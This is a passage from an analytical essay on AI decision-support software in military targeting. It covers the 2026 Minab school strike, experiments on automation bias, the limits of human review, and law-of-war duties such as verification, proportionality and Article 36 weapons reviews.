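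In March, unnamed officials told The New York Times that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same, citing its sources. It added that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite pictures with new ones, and that it was unclear whether anyone had requested such a review.

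The story changed in September, when Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's (2026) summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, investigators found that flawed intelligence, old images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The headline, from a newsletter hostile to the administration, overstates the finding, because AI was only one of several factors and officials faulted people for relying on it too much.

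According to the Chinese summary, which is more specific about the overreliance, some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. Maven evidently did not flag the school. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

The March and September accounts are compatible. People mislabeled the site and did not correct the label, so AI did not cause the error in the sense most people had in mind in March. But the staff may have let the error through because they believed software was checking for errors of this kind. This would be a form of automation bias in which people assume nothing is wrong because the software has not warned them. Unlike a doubtful recommendation, a missing warning gives an analyst nothing to question.

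It is also uncertain whether Maven could have caught the error. The analyst's note was outside the main database, and no public account establishes whether the platform had access to it. The platform used satellite pictures, but a model trained to detect military vehicles would not normally flag a soccer field. A program that compared old and recent pictures of each target might have flagged the change, if someone had built it and set it to look for school-sized changes at every site on the list.

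The strike might well have happened without Maven, since the label was years old and a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy was an obvious target for the first day of a war. A slower campaign might have given someone time to look at a new photograph, or it might have begun with the same list and the same mistake. Lawfare argues that insufficient or inappropriate data probably led to the strike and that AI lets bad data do damage at unprecedented speed and scale. Officials' accounts strongly support the claim about data, but the claim about speed remains an inference in the case of Minab because officials have not explained how long anyone spent on the school's entry.

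Staff cuts may have mattered as much as software. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon had removed key civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. This left fewer people to check whether the target list still described each building correctly.

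The public's knowledge of AI's part in the strike comes from officials speaking anonymously about an unreleased report. Investigators submitted their results to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the document had been nearly finished for months, and that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not come out before the November 3 elections.

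### The September 2026 hearing

Three days before Bloomberg's account appeared, the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Much of the testimony was about whether people can verify targets at the speed these systems allow, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

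Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that these shorter decision times make it hard to determine afterward whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

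The Pentagon's own claims give some reason for concern. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people divided all of those decisions among themselves for review, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

The actual pace in Iran was slower. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, so with 100 reviewers always on duty, a reviewer could have spent more than two hours on each target. Many of the targets were on lists well before the war, so staff could also have checked them in advance. It is unclear how many people checked them, or for how long. But Minab shows that time is not enough by itself. The government had about seven years to connect the analyst's note to the target record, and a reviewer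 who spent two hours reading the old file would still have seen the site listed as a naval base.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, argued at the hearing that policymakers should ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterward, as well as how autonomous it is. He said that statistical software can give very different outputs after small changes in its inputs, and that it may be hard to reconstruct why a complex system produced a recommendation. He also called for special training for people who work on targeting.

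These questions apply to both Maven and autonomous weapons, so they can be answered without settling what counts as a weapon system. An audit would need a record of which software contributed to which strike, and Central Command's answers about al-Rawi's death suggest it had no such record for the strikes of February 2024.

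## Whether human approval is a real check

The rules on autonomous weapons do not cover advisory software because a person decides on each attack. Supporters of this approach expect that person to catch most of the software's mistakes. Dorsey (2025) writes in *Proportionality under Pressure* that people therefore often regard errors in advisory software as non-critical.

The expectation is reasonable only if four things are true of the person who approves the target:

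- Time: the reviewer can examine each target before approving it.
- Independent information: the reviewer has evidence that did not come from the software.
- Competence: the reviewer can judge that evidence and knows how the software tends to fail.
- Freedom to refuse: the reviewer can reject a target without being punished for it.

Human Rights Watch has a similar list: training, information, time and procedures. An army could meet all four, but its advisory software can fall outside both Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva definition even if it doesn't.

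### How long a review takes

Suppose software produces 1,000 targets and one person has to review each of them.

| Time per target | Total time | People needed to finish in one day, on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 hours | 7 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 125 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 hours | 625 |

One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds reviewing each target, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. A reviewer can read a name and an address in 20 seconds, but with an hour they can open the target folder, compare old pictures with new ones and call the office that supplied the intelligence.

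A standard of one hour per target could be met. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, which would take 43 people working eight-hour shifts, and Maven has more than 100,000 users. Adding commanders is harder than adding reviewers, and a commander who spent one minute on each of the 340 targets would spend almost six hours a day on approvals.

A shortage of time is mostly the result of choices about staffing and pace. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method cannot use the resulting time pressure as an excuse. The argument is weaker for a rocket truck that will drive away in ten minutes, but most targets on a planned list are buildings, which do not move. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems in the Iran war largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. That is a likely result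 when an army buys software that finds targets faster but does not add reviewers.

### Whether the reviewer has other evidence

More time helps little if the reviewer spends it rereading the software's own evidence. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 targets are correct and 100 are wrong. A reviewer with fresh drone pictures and a separate informant catches 80 of the errors but also rejects 90 correct targets. Her list then has 810 correct targets and 20 wrong ones, so it is about 98 percent correct.

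Suppose software lists 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly, and a second reviewer sees only the evidence the software used. That evidence made the 100 errors look like targets, so they will probably look like targets to him too. If he reviews all 1,000 files, catches ten of the errors and rejects 45 correct targets, the share of correct targets on the list rises from 90 to 90.5 percent.

These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. An analyst who checks a man's score against the phone records that produced it may find a typing error, but she will not find out that he lent his phone to his brother.

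A near miss in spring 2026 shows how an error can pass from one person to the next. An intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program circulated across the US military, which began planning to act on it, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The report was false, and an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error.

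Human checking did eventually catch the error, but only after the analyst had missed it and others had acted on it. The public accounts do not cover how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error was found. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on.

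### Experiments on following AI advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no warning. Some staff apparently made the second mistake before the Minab strike. The experiments below test only whether people act on wrong advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. (Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive.) Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still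 in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

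These figures measure how much people relied on advice, and relying on advice is not always a mistake. A person who is guessing loses nothing by following it, and the average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, a careful look was enough to find the right answer. Across all trials in those rounds, including those where the AI's advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and civilians in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice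 scores.

This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest military training may be the reason, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. They were students answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, with no superior waiting for a target.

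Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that undue distrust was more common than undue trust. That conclusion is doubtful because the trials counted seem to include ones in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so one would expect about 524 trials with advice in total. The reported count is 516. If so, a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would have counted as rejecting correct advice.

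*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. The researchers ran two simulated drone missions, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. Participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

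| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct at first | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. Participants still changed their identification 65 percent of the time with a version that gave its opinion only in a text box. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answers became about 16 percent more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

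The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. Participants could not look at the symbol again, so they had only a weak memory of it to weigh against the robot's advice. The experiment is therefore a poor model of a board with a full target folder, but a better one of a reviewer whose only evidence comes from the software. In the aircraft task, where participants could check the picture, far fewer followed wrong advice. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison only suggests that people defer most when they cannot check.

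None of these experiments tested experienced officers or advice from a language model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures the choices language models make in a simulated military crisis, but not whether an officer would notice a bad one.

Better software may also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Even so, better software can lead to fewer wrong targets overall. If software is right 99 percent of the time and nobody checks it, 1 percent of its targets are wrong. If it is right 90 percent of the time and a reviewer catches four-fifths of the errors, about 2 percent are wrong. But in the first case safety depends entirely on the software, so having a reviewer is no reason to skip testing it.

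### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known military case of automation bias involves the Patriot missile system. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery protecting an airfield in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Its two crew members died. In early April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that the system had mistaken both aircraft for enemy missiles.

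The crew that fired on the Tornado had about 60 seconds to decide, according to a 2004 article in The Times listed in the AI Incident Database. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that a British inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the system classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and the lack of an identification signal from the Tornado.

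Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* names automation bias among Patriot crews as a main contributor. Patriot's designers automated everything they could and left operators to watch for mistakes and override them, which people find hard to do well. Hawley, the Army psychologist who wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), has more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and similar systems. Breaking Defense quotes him as calling an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

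The crews had some independent information. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, told the Los Angeles Times that the United States and Britain controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft had to be theirs. But this would have helped a crew only if they first doubted that the object on the screen was a missile.

Approving a target list should be easier than supervising a Patriot air-defense battery. A Patriot crew that hesitates over a real missile may be dead a minute later, while a staff officer who delays approving a strike on a building for a day usually loses only an opportunity. A Patriot in automatic mode also fires unless someone stops it, whereas a building on a list isn't struck until someone approves it. Officers who approve a planned list can therefore seldom excuse a mistake by saying they had only seconds to decide.

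A Patriot missile crew handles a few objects at a time, but someone reviewing a target list may approve hundreds of targets that all look much alike. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that pilots supervising armed drones might overlook one wrong entry in a rapidly produced list.

Targeting staff also get less feedback on their mistakes than Patriot crews do. An ally soon reports a missing aircraft, but staff who bomb the wrong house may never hear about it. After the shootdowns, the US military barred Patriot crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The same fix isn't available for a target list, because a person already approves it.

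### Whether a reviewer can refuse

People who defend human control often think of someone like Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a computer warning of an American missile launch, judged it false and did not alert his superiors. Keating uses him as the model of a human in the loop. Petrov was right, but he took a considerable risk, and a safeguard that depends on such courage will not work every day.

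Reviewers of target lists nearly always have the formal authority to reject targets, but they also face less formal pressure, such as the demands for more targets that an Israeli officer described. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists organizational pressure, stress and uncertainty among the factors that make decisions with AI less reliable.

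A reviewer who wants to avoid trouble may find it safer to approve a target than to refuse it. Superiors can count approved targets the same day, while evidence of a wrong strike may take months to emerge, if it ever does. This delay may outweigh the greater blame that a wrong strike should bring compared with a missed target. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction, which ought to make refusal easier.

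An army's procedures can also take away the freedom to refuse. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors are the organization's fault and not due to individual bias. The experiments could not test for this, because their participants had no commanding officer.

### The mistakes people make without AI

Defenders of advisory software can fairly reply that people relying on their own judgment also make serious mistakes. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If they had trusted the system more, everyone on board the plane might have survived.

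People also get tired. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) begins with Ramos's Ranger platoon twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. Staff officers without AI can also work from bad lists, and it was people who labeled the Minab school a military site.

Good advice can improve decisions. Among Horowitz and Kahn's less self-confident participants, those with little background in AI used its advice accurately about half the time, while those with the most background did so nearly 70 percent of the time. Dorsey, who is mainly concerned with the risks, accepts that advisory software can sometimes help protect civilians.

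This is a good argument for using such software, and perhaps using more of it, but not for exempting it from rules on the grounds that a person approves its output. If people are tired, biased and dependent on bad lists, they are also unreliable as the only safeguard against the software's mistakes.

### Ways to make the check more reliable

A general warning that a result is uncertain does little to change reviewers' behavior. Holbrook's robot gave a warning that it could make mistakes, and most people still deferred to it. The cadets did respond to more specific information. They switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested, although in the experiment that description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An army that overstates how well its software has been tested could therefore make its best-trained reviewers more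 likely to follow bad advice.

Contrary evidence is probably more useful than a confidence score. Next to the score that makes the man who visits the repair yard look like a courier, a screen could show that he also repairs trucks for farmers. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify outputs independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, and recommends consistent designs that account for human limits.

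Reviewers could also be required to form their own view before they see the software's recommendation, or be shown the recommendation only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to think analytically reduced overtrust. In their own study, participants answered before hearing from the robot and still reversed most of the answers it disputed. Answering first may help, but reviewers still need evidence they can go back and check.

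Requiring a second source addresses that problem. The case for it rests more on the probability of independent sources sharing an error than on experiments, and it works only if the second source is separate from the first. After Minab, Palantir upgraded Maven to review its underlying intelligence again before making recommendations, Keating reports. Central Command also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). A program that compares each record with recent satellite pictures could catch another mislabeled school, but one that rereads the same database would probably repeat the old label.

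Armies could also track how often reviewers reject recommendations. A reviewer who approves 1,000 targets in a row may not be checking them, or the list may be very accurate. A higher rejection rate also proves little by itself. The reviewer with the drone pictures rejected 170 of her 1,000 targets and raised the list's accuracy from 90 to about 98 percent. Someone who rejected 170 at random would have the same rejection rate but leave the accuracy at about 90 percent. To tell the two apart, an army would have to know which targets were wrong. It could, for instance, plant known errors in a practice list and count how many each reviewer finds.

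## What the law of war requires of those who rely on a recommendation

International humanitarian law has no special rules for targets that software recommends. An officer who approves a target from a ranked list has the same duties as one who found it with binoculars. The ICRC stresses that the people using a system must comply with the law. It warns against the "human rubber stamp", someone who attacks on the software's output alone, ignoring other reasonably available information.

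Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to it. Customary law, which develops from what states generally do and accept as law, still binds them to many of the same duties.

| Duty | Article | Position of the United States and Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives | 48, 52(2) | Bound by custom |
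| Do everything feasible to verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | Bound by custom to take feasible steps |
| In case of doubt, treat people, homes and schools as civilian | 50(1), 52(3) | Content of the customary rule disputed |
| Choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Bound by custom to take feasible steps |
| Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Bound by custom |
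| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | 57(2)(b) | Bound by custom |
| Review new weapons, means and methods of warfare | 36 | Customary status unsettled |

Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that the United States and Israel both accept the Protocol's definition of a military objective as customary law. They have been less clear about what an attacker must do when a target's status is in doubt. The Pentagon once denied, in its *Law of War Manual*, that customary law contains a presumption of civilian status. Since July 2023 it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that in case of doubt an army must verify carefully before it attacks.

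### Verification and doubt

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that an army may therefore weigh the time and staff a check requires, and the targets missed because of it, against the civilians it would spare. These burdens can excuse an army from making a particular check, but never from the ban on deliberately attacking civilians.

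Suppose a slower version of a program would halve its errors. On a list of 1,000 people, it would keep off 100 civilians if two in ten of the people the program flags are civilians, but only five if one in 100 is. The delay might be legally required in the first case and not in the second. An army can make this comparison only if it knows the program's error rate, and Wolf considers measuring that rate the first possible precaution.

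Wolf thinks the duty to verify targets starts long before a person approves one, when an army decides whom it may lawfully attack, chooses software to find them, picks the features the software looks for and sets the threshold. Discussion of verification usually focuses on the person who gives the later approval. One can object that Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that an engineer who sets a threshold months beforehand does neither. Wolf replies that the rule could not protect civilians if an army could lawfully be careful at one stage and careless at the next. When NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after mistaking it for another building, careful legal advice about the intended building would not have helped the people in the embassy.

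The choice of features matters because most have no legal significance in themselves. Transporting munitions for an armed group can make a person a lawful target, but frequently changing phones cannot. Wolf calls such phone changes a proxy, a feature that tends to go with being a fighter. A uniform is also a proxy, and a very good one where armies make sure that their soldiers, and nobody else, wear it. Weak proxies can become stronger in combination, but few fighters show all of them. In one of Wolf's examples, flagging only people who show every feature produces one error per 100 people but misses half of the fighters, which gives an army a reason to accept a looser match.

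A human check can correct a program's list of targets only if it catches the program's errors. Officers reportedly checked that Lavender's targets were male. That check could reveal that a woman had been flagged by mistake, but every wrongly flagged man would have passed it.

Some doubt remains before almost any attack, so states do not read the presumption of civilian status as requiring certainty. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it said the presumption that a person is a civilian applied only if substantial doubt remained after a commander had assessed the available information. Schmitt describes the general standard as reasonable grounds to believe that the target is lawful.

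The school in Minab shows why verification has to come before the presumption. Article 52(3) names schools among the places an attacker must presume to be civilian in case of doubt, but staff who trusted the old label had no doubt to resolve. A recent satellite picture would have given them one. For a fixed site on a list that staff had worked on for weeks, looking at such a picture seems clearly feasible. (Who would be liable for failing to look is a separate question.)

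### When a score of 80 percent is enough

Suppose the software in the repair-yard example gives the man who visits every few days a score of 80. That score only means there is an 80 percent chance he is a fighter if someone has tested the software on people whose status is known and found that about 80 of every 100 who scored 80 were fighters.

Even then, the figure may not apply in another town. Say the test took place where one man in 20 was a fighter. In a town where only one in 200 is, a man with the same habits would have about a 28 percent chance of being a fighter, because a much larger share of the men with those habits would be civilians.

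Even if 80 percent is right for this town, one in five men like him is a civilian. He is not about to attack anyone, and a drone could watch the yard tomorrow. An analyst has reread his phone records, but that adds nothing because the software already used them. The score is not enough to justify approving an attack on him now, because the commander would be skipping a feasible check despite serious doubt.

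Now suppose a drone has filmed him loading rockets onto a truck on two nights. If such footage is 20 times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian, the odds that he is a fighter rise from 4:1 to 80:1, a probability of about 99 percent. The footage also shows conduct that can make a person a lawful target, while the score showed only that his habits resemble a fighter's. A reasonable commander could now conclude that attacking him is lawful, subject to the rules on harm to others nearby.

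The score was 80 both times. In the second case the staff used it mainly to decide where to send the drone, which is much safer than putting him straight on a strike list.

The law sets no numerical threshold, whether 80 or 99 percent. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the idea that a single level of certainty is "certain enough" for every attack, partly because commanders do not make decisions that way. A commander whose troops are under rocket fire from the yard may reasonably act on less evidence than one planning a strike for next week. Urgency reduces the number of feasible checks, but it does not make the score more accurate.

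Dorsey describes the test of reasonableness as what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions. Such a commander would want to know how the software's makers tested it, on whom, and what evidence it used. Relying on a score without knowing any of this is hard to call reasonable.

### How numbers change proportionality judgments

Attacking a correctly identified fighter can still be unlawful if the attack is disproportionate. The commander has to judge proportionality before the attack, from the information available at the time. There is no formula for this judgment, since civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit.

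Dorsey fears that software will make it look as though there were one. Her main example, the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", is older than the current systems. The United States and some allies have used this value to set how many civilian deaths an officer may accept in a strike before a superior has to approve it. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018, according to her later article, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026).

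A cutoff for expected civilian deaths only determines who must approve a strike, but officers can easily treat it as the amount of harm the law allows. Suppose the cutoff is ten. A strike on a junior courier that would probably kill eight civilians needs no higher approval, although that harm may be plainly excessive. A strike that would probably kill twelve civilians but stop an imminent rocket attack on a city needs a superior's approval, although it may well be lawful.

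Dorsey also warns of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number they see. The software projected one civilian casualty for the strike on the repair yard. If the staff later learn that three families have moved in next door, they may raise the estimate to three or four when they should start the count over. She also worries that commanders who keep following the software's estimates will gradually lose the ability to make their own.

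She bases her case on general psychology and the history of quantified warfare, not on measurements of commanders' proportionality decisions. Her concern is reasonable because anchoring is well established in other settings, but nobody knows how strongly it affects these decisions. In Gaza, the high limits on civilian deaths reportedly came from direct orders, which independent thinking about an estimate would not have changed.

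Dorsey's argument about the order of the duties is stronger. In the 2026 article she insists that an army must first take precautions, and that proportionality applies to whatever harm remains after that. If software predicts five civilian deaths from bombing a man at home, the staff may start debating whether five is too many when they should first ask whether they could attack him on the road. Wolf makes a similar point about "Where's Daddy?", since waiting for a man to reach his family home appears to increase civilian harm.

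Once software can forecast that bombing a substation will cut off a hospital's water, a commander can hardly call that harm unforeseeable. Geairon argues that such tools create no new legal duties but raise the level of diligence expected under the existing ones. She cautions that some harm is hard to quantify. Damage to a school may also deprive a neighborhood of a shelter and a meeting place, and a model that counts casualties will leave out that loss.

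### Duties before and after the commander's decision

These duties arise at several stages of targeting. Verification mostly takes place during target development, the choice of weapon during capabilities analysis, and the final proportionality judgment during the commander's decision. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) follow advisory software through this cycle. They argue that it increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets, which can limit or even exclude people's involvement in legally significant decisions. They therefore reject the common view that the software merely assists. They also argue that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can distort human oversight.

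Dorsey and Bo's case study is Israel's reported use of AI since October 2023, so it shares the uncertainties of the anonymous accounts from Gaza. But their point about the targeting cycle would hold without that evidence, because software may have supplied most of the facts before a target reaches the commander. For this reason, they want regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

Under Article 57(2)(b), an approved attack must still be cancelled if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Suppose that on Monday a commander approves an attack on the man at the yard, relying on the man's score and an informant. On Tuesday new data suggest that his brother has been using the phone, and the score falls from 80 to 40. If the new score stays in a database and the aircrew has only the coordinates, nobody who can stop the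 attack will learn that the target is in doubt.

Article 57(1) also requires constant care to spare civilians, and sending an alert when the evidence for an approved target changes should not be difficult. An army would therefore have a poor defense if it argued that the problem never became apparent to the crew. Armies that let software add names quickly should ensure that it can withdraw them just as quickly.

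### Whether the tools can help commanders comply

Schmitt takes a much more favorable view of these tools. He argues that an army with many sensors collects more information than its analysts can read, and that overlooked intelligence causes targeting errors. Software can find the relevant records, replace old data faster and leave analysts more time for each target. It may also show which part of a building the enemy uses, so that planners can choose a smaller bomb. He thinks failing to use such a system could in some circumstances breach the duty to take precautions.

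He also doubts that commanders defer to machines as readily as critics fear, since in his experience many trust their own instincts more.

Schmitt says he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel uses the systems. His account of Lavender as a database with no predictive function follows the IDF's description, which is disputed. If Lavender did rank people, his argument that it makes records easier to find covers only part of what it did. He accepts that the benefits depend on the accuracy of the process behind the output, and he finds reports of officers accepting whatever the systems produced "especially troubling".

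His general argument is still sound. An army that had a program able to catch outdated target records and left it switched off would have to explain why. But the argument depends on evidence that a tool reduces errors, so an army that relies on this argument needs to have measured those errors.

### Whether Article 36 requires a review

The rules so far apply to particular attacks. Article 36 applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war. A review could therefore find a fault in a target-list program before anyone used it.

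The Protocol does not define "means" or "method". The ICRC treats weapons as means and the way forces use them as methods. It therefore says that states must review advisory software that is part of a weapon system or of the process for using one. It says states should also consider reviewing any AI involved in decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice.

In a 2022 post on the ICRC's law blog, the researcher Klaudia Klonowska goes further and calls for a review of "technologies of warfare". She argues that equipment other than weapons can change what an army can do as much as weapons can.

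The case against reviewing these tools under Article 36 starts with the article's wording. Lawyers traditionally use "method of warfare" for ways of fighting, such as starving civilians or pretending to surrender, and a program that sorts phone records is not obviously one of these. Klonowska's broader term could cover even a spreadsheet used at headquarters. A review might also achieve little, because a general tool can nearly always be used lawfully. Schmitt finds nothing inherently unlawful about the Gospel or Lavender, and Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, which is far more critical of Israel, treats Gaza as more a failure to follow basic duties than a straightforward breach of Article 36.

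The objection is strongest if the review covers only the program. But an army adopts a whole procedure, such as bombing people who score above 80 once an officer has checked that they are male. That is a way of using weapons, so it fits the term "method of warfare" fairly well. A lawyer can also assess it. Wolf would look at the program's error rate and the share of errors that its human reviewers catch. If the error rate were still very high after their checks, attacks based on the procedure could be indiscriminate, which Article 51(4) prohibits.

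Little is known about what states do in practice, because Article 36 does not require them to publish their reviews and they seldom do. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy, which does not clearly cover advisory software. For cyber tools, a 2011 US Air Force instruction required legal review of software meant to disrupt or destroy an enemy's computers, but not of software used only to get into them and collect data. By that logic, a target-list program looks more like intelligence equipment than a weapon. No state is known to have published a review of such a program, so the ICRC's position is an interpretation of the treaty, not a description of settled practice.

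### Reviewing software that changes every week

Traditional legal reviews suit weapons that stay the same for years. A target-list program may get new code or a retrained model every week, and lawyers cannot repeat the whole review each time. The ICRC says states must update a review when they use the software in a new way or when a modification alters its function or effects. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide which modifications alter the software's function or effects.

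One solution is to approve the program within fixed limits. The review would specify the kinds of target, the region, the data sources, the threshold, the highest acceptable error rate and the checks that people must make. Technicians would test each update against those limits, and lawyers would review the program again if an update fell outside them. The table applies this approach to some possible changes.

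| Change | New legal review? |
|---|---|
| The map loads faster and the output is the same | No |
| A retrained model stays within the approved error rate | No, but keep a record of the test |
| Officers lower the threshold from 80 to 60 | Yes, although the code is the same |
| A new screen hides evidence against a target | Yes, because reviewers may catch fewer errors |
| The army uses the program in another country | Yes |
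| One analyst checks each target where two did before | Yes |

Half of these changes involve no new code, so a review of software updates alone would miss them. The ICRC therefore wants reviews to consider how people behave with a system, including automation bias, as well as its technical features. Even if the program stays the same, its training data become less useful once fighting starts, because the enemy adapts and civilians move.

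Small changes can add up too. If each weekly update raises a program's error rate by a tenth of a percentage point, a rate that began at 3 percent will be above 8 percent after a year, though no single update looked important. Technicians should therefore compare every update with the version the lawyers approved as well as with last week's.

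## Who answers for a wrong strike

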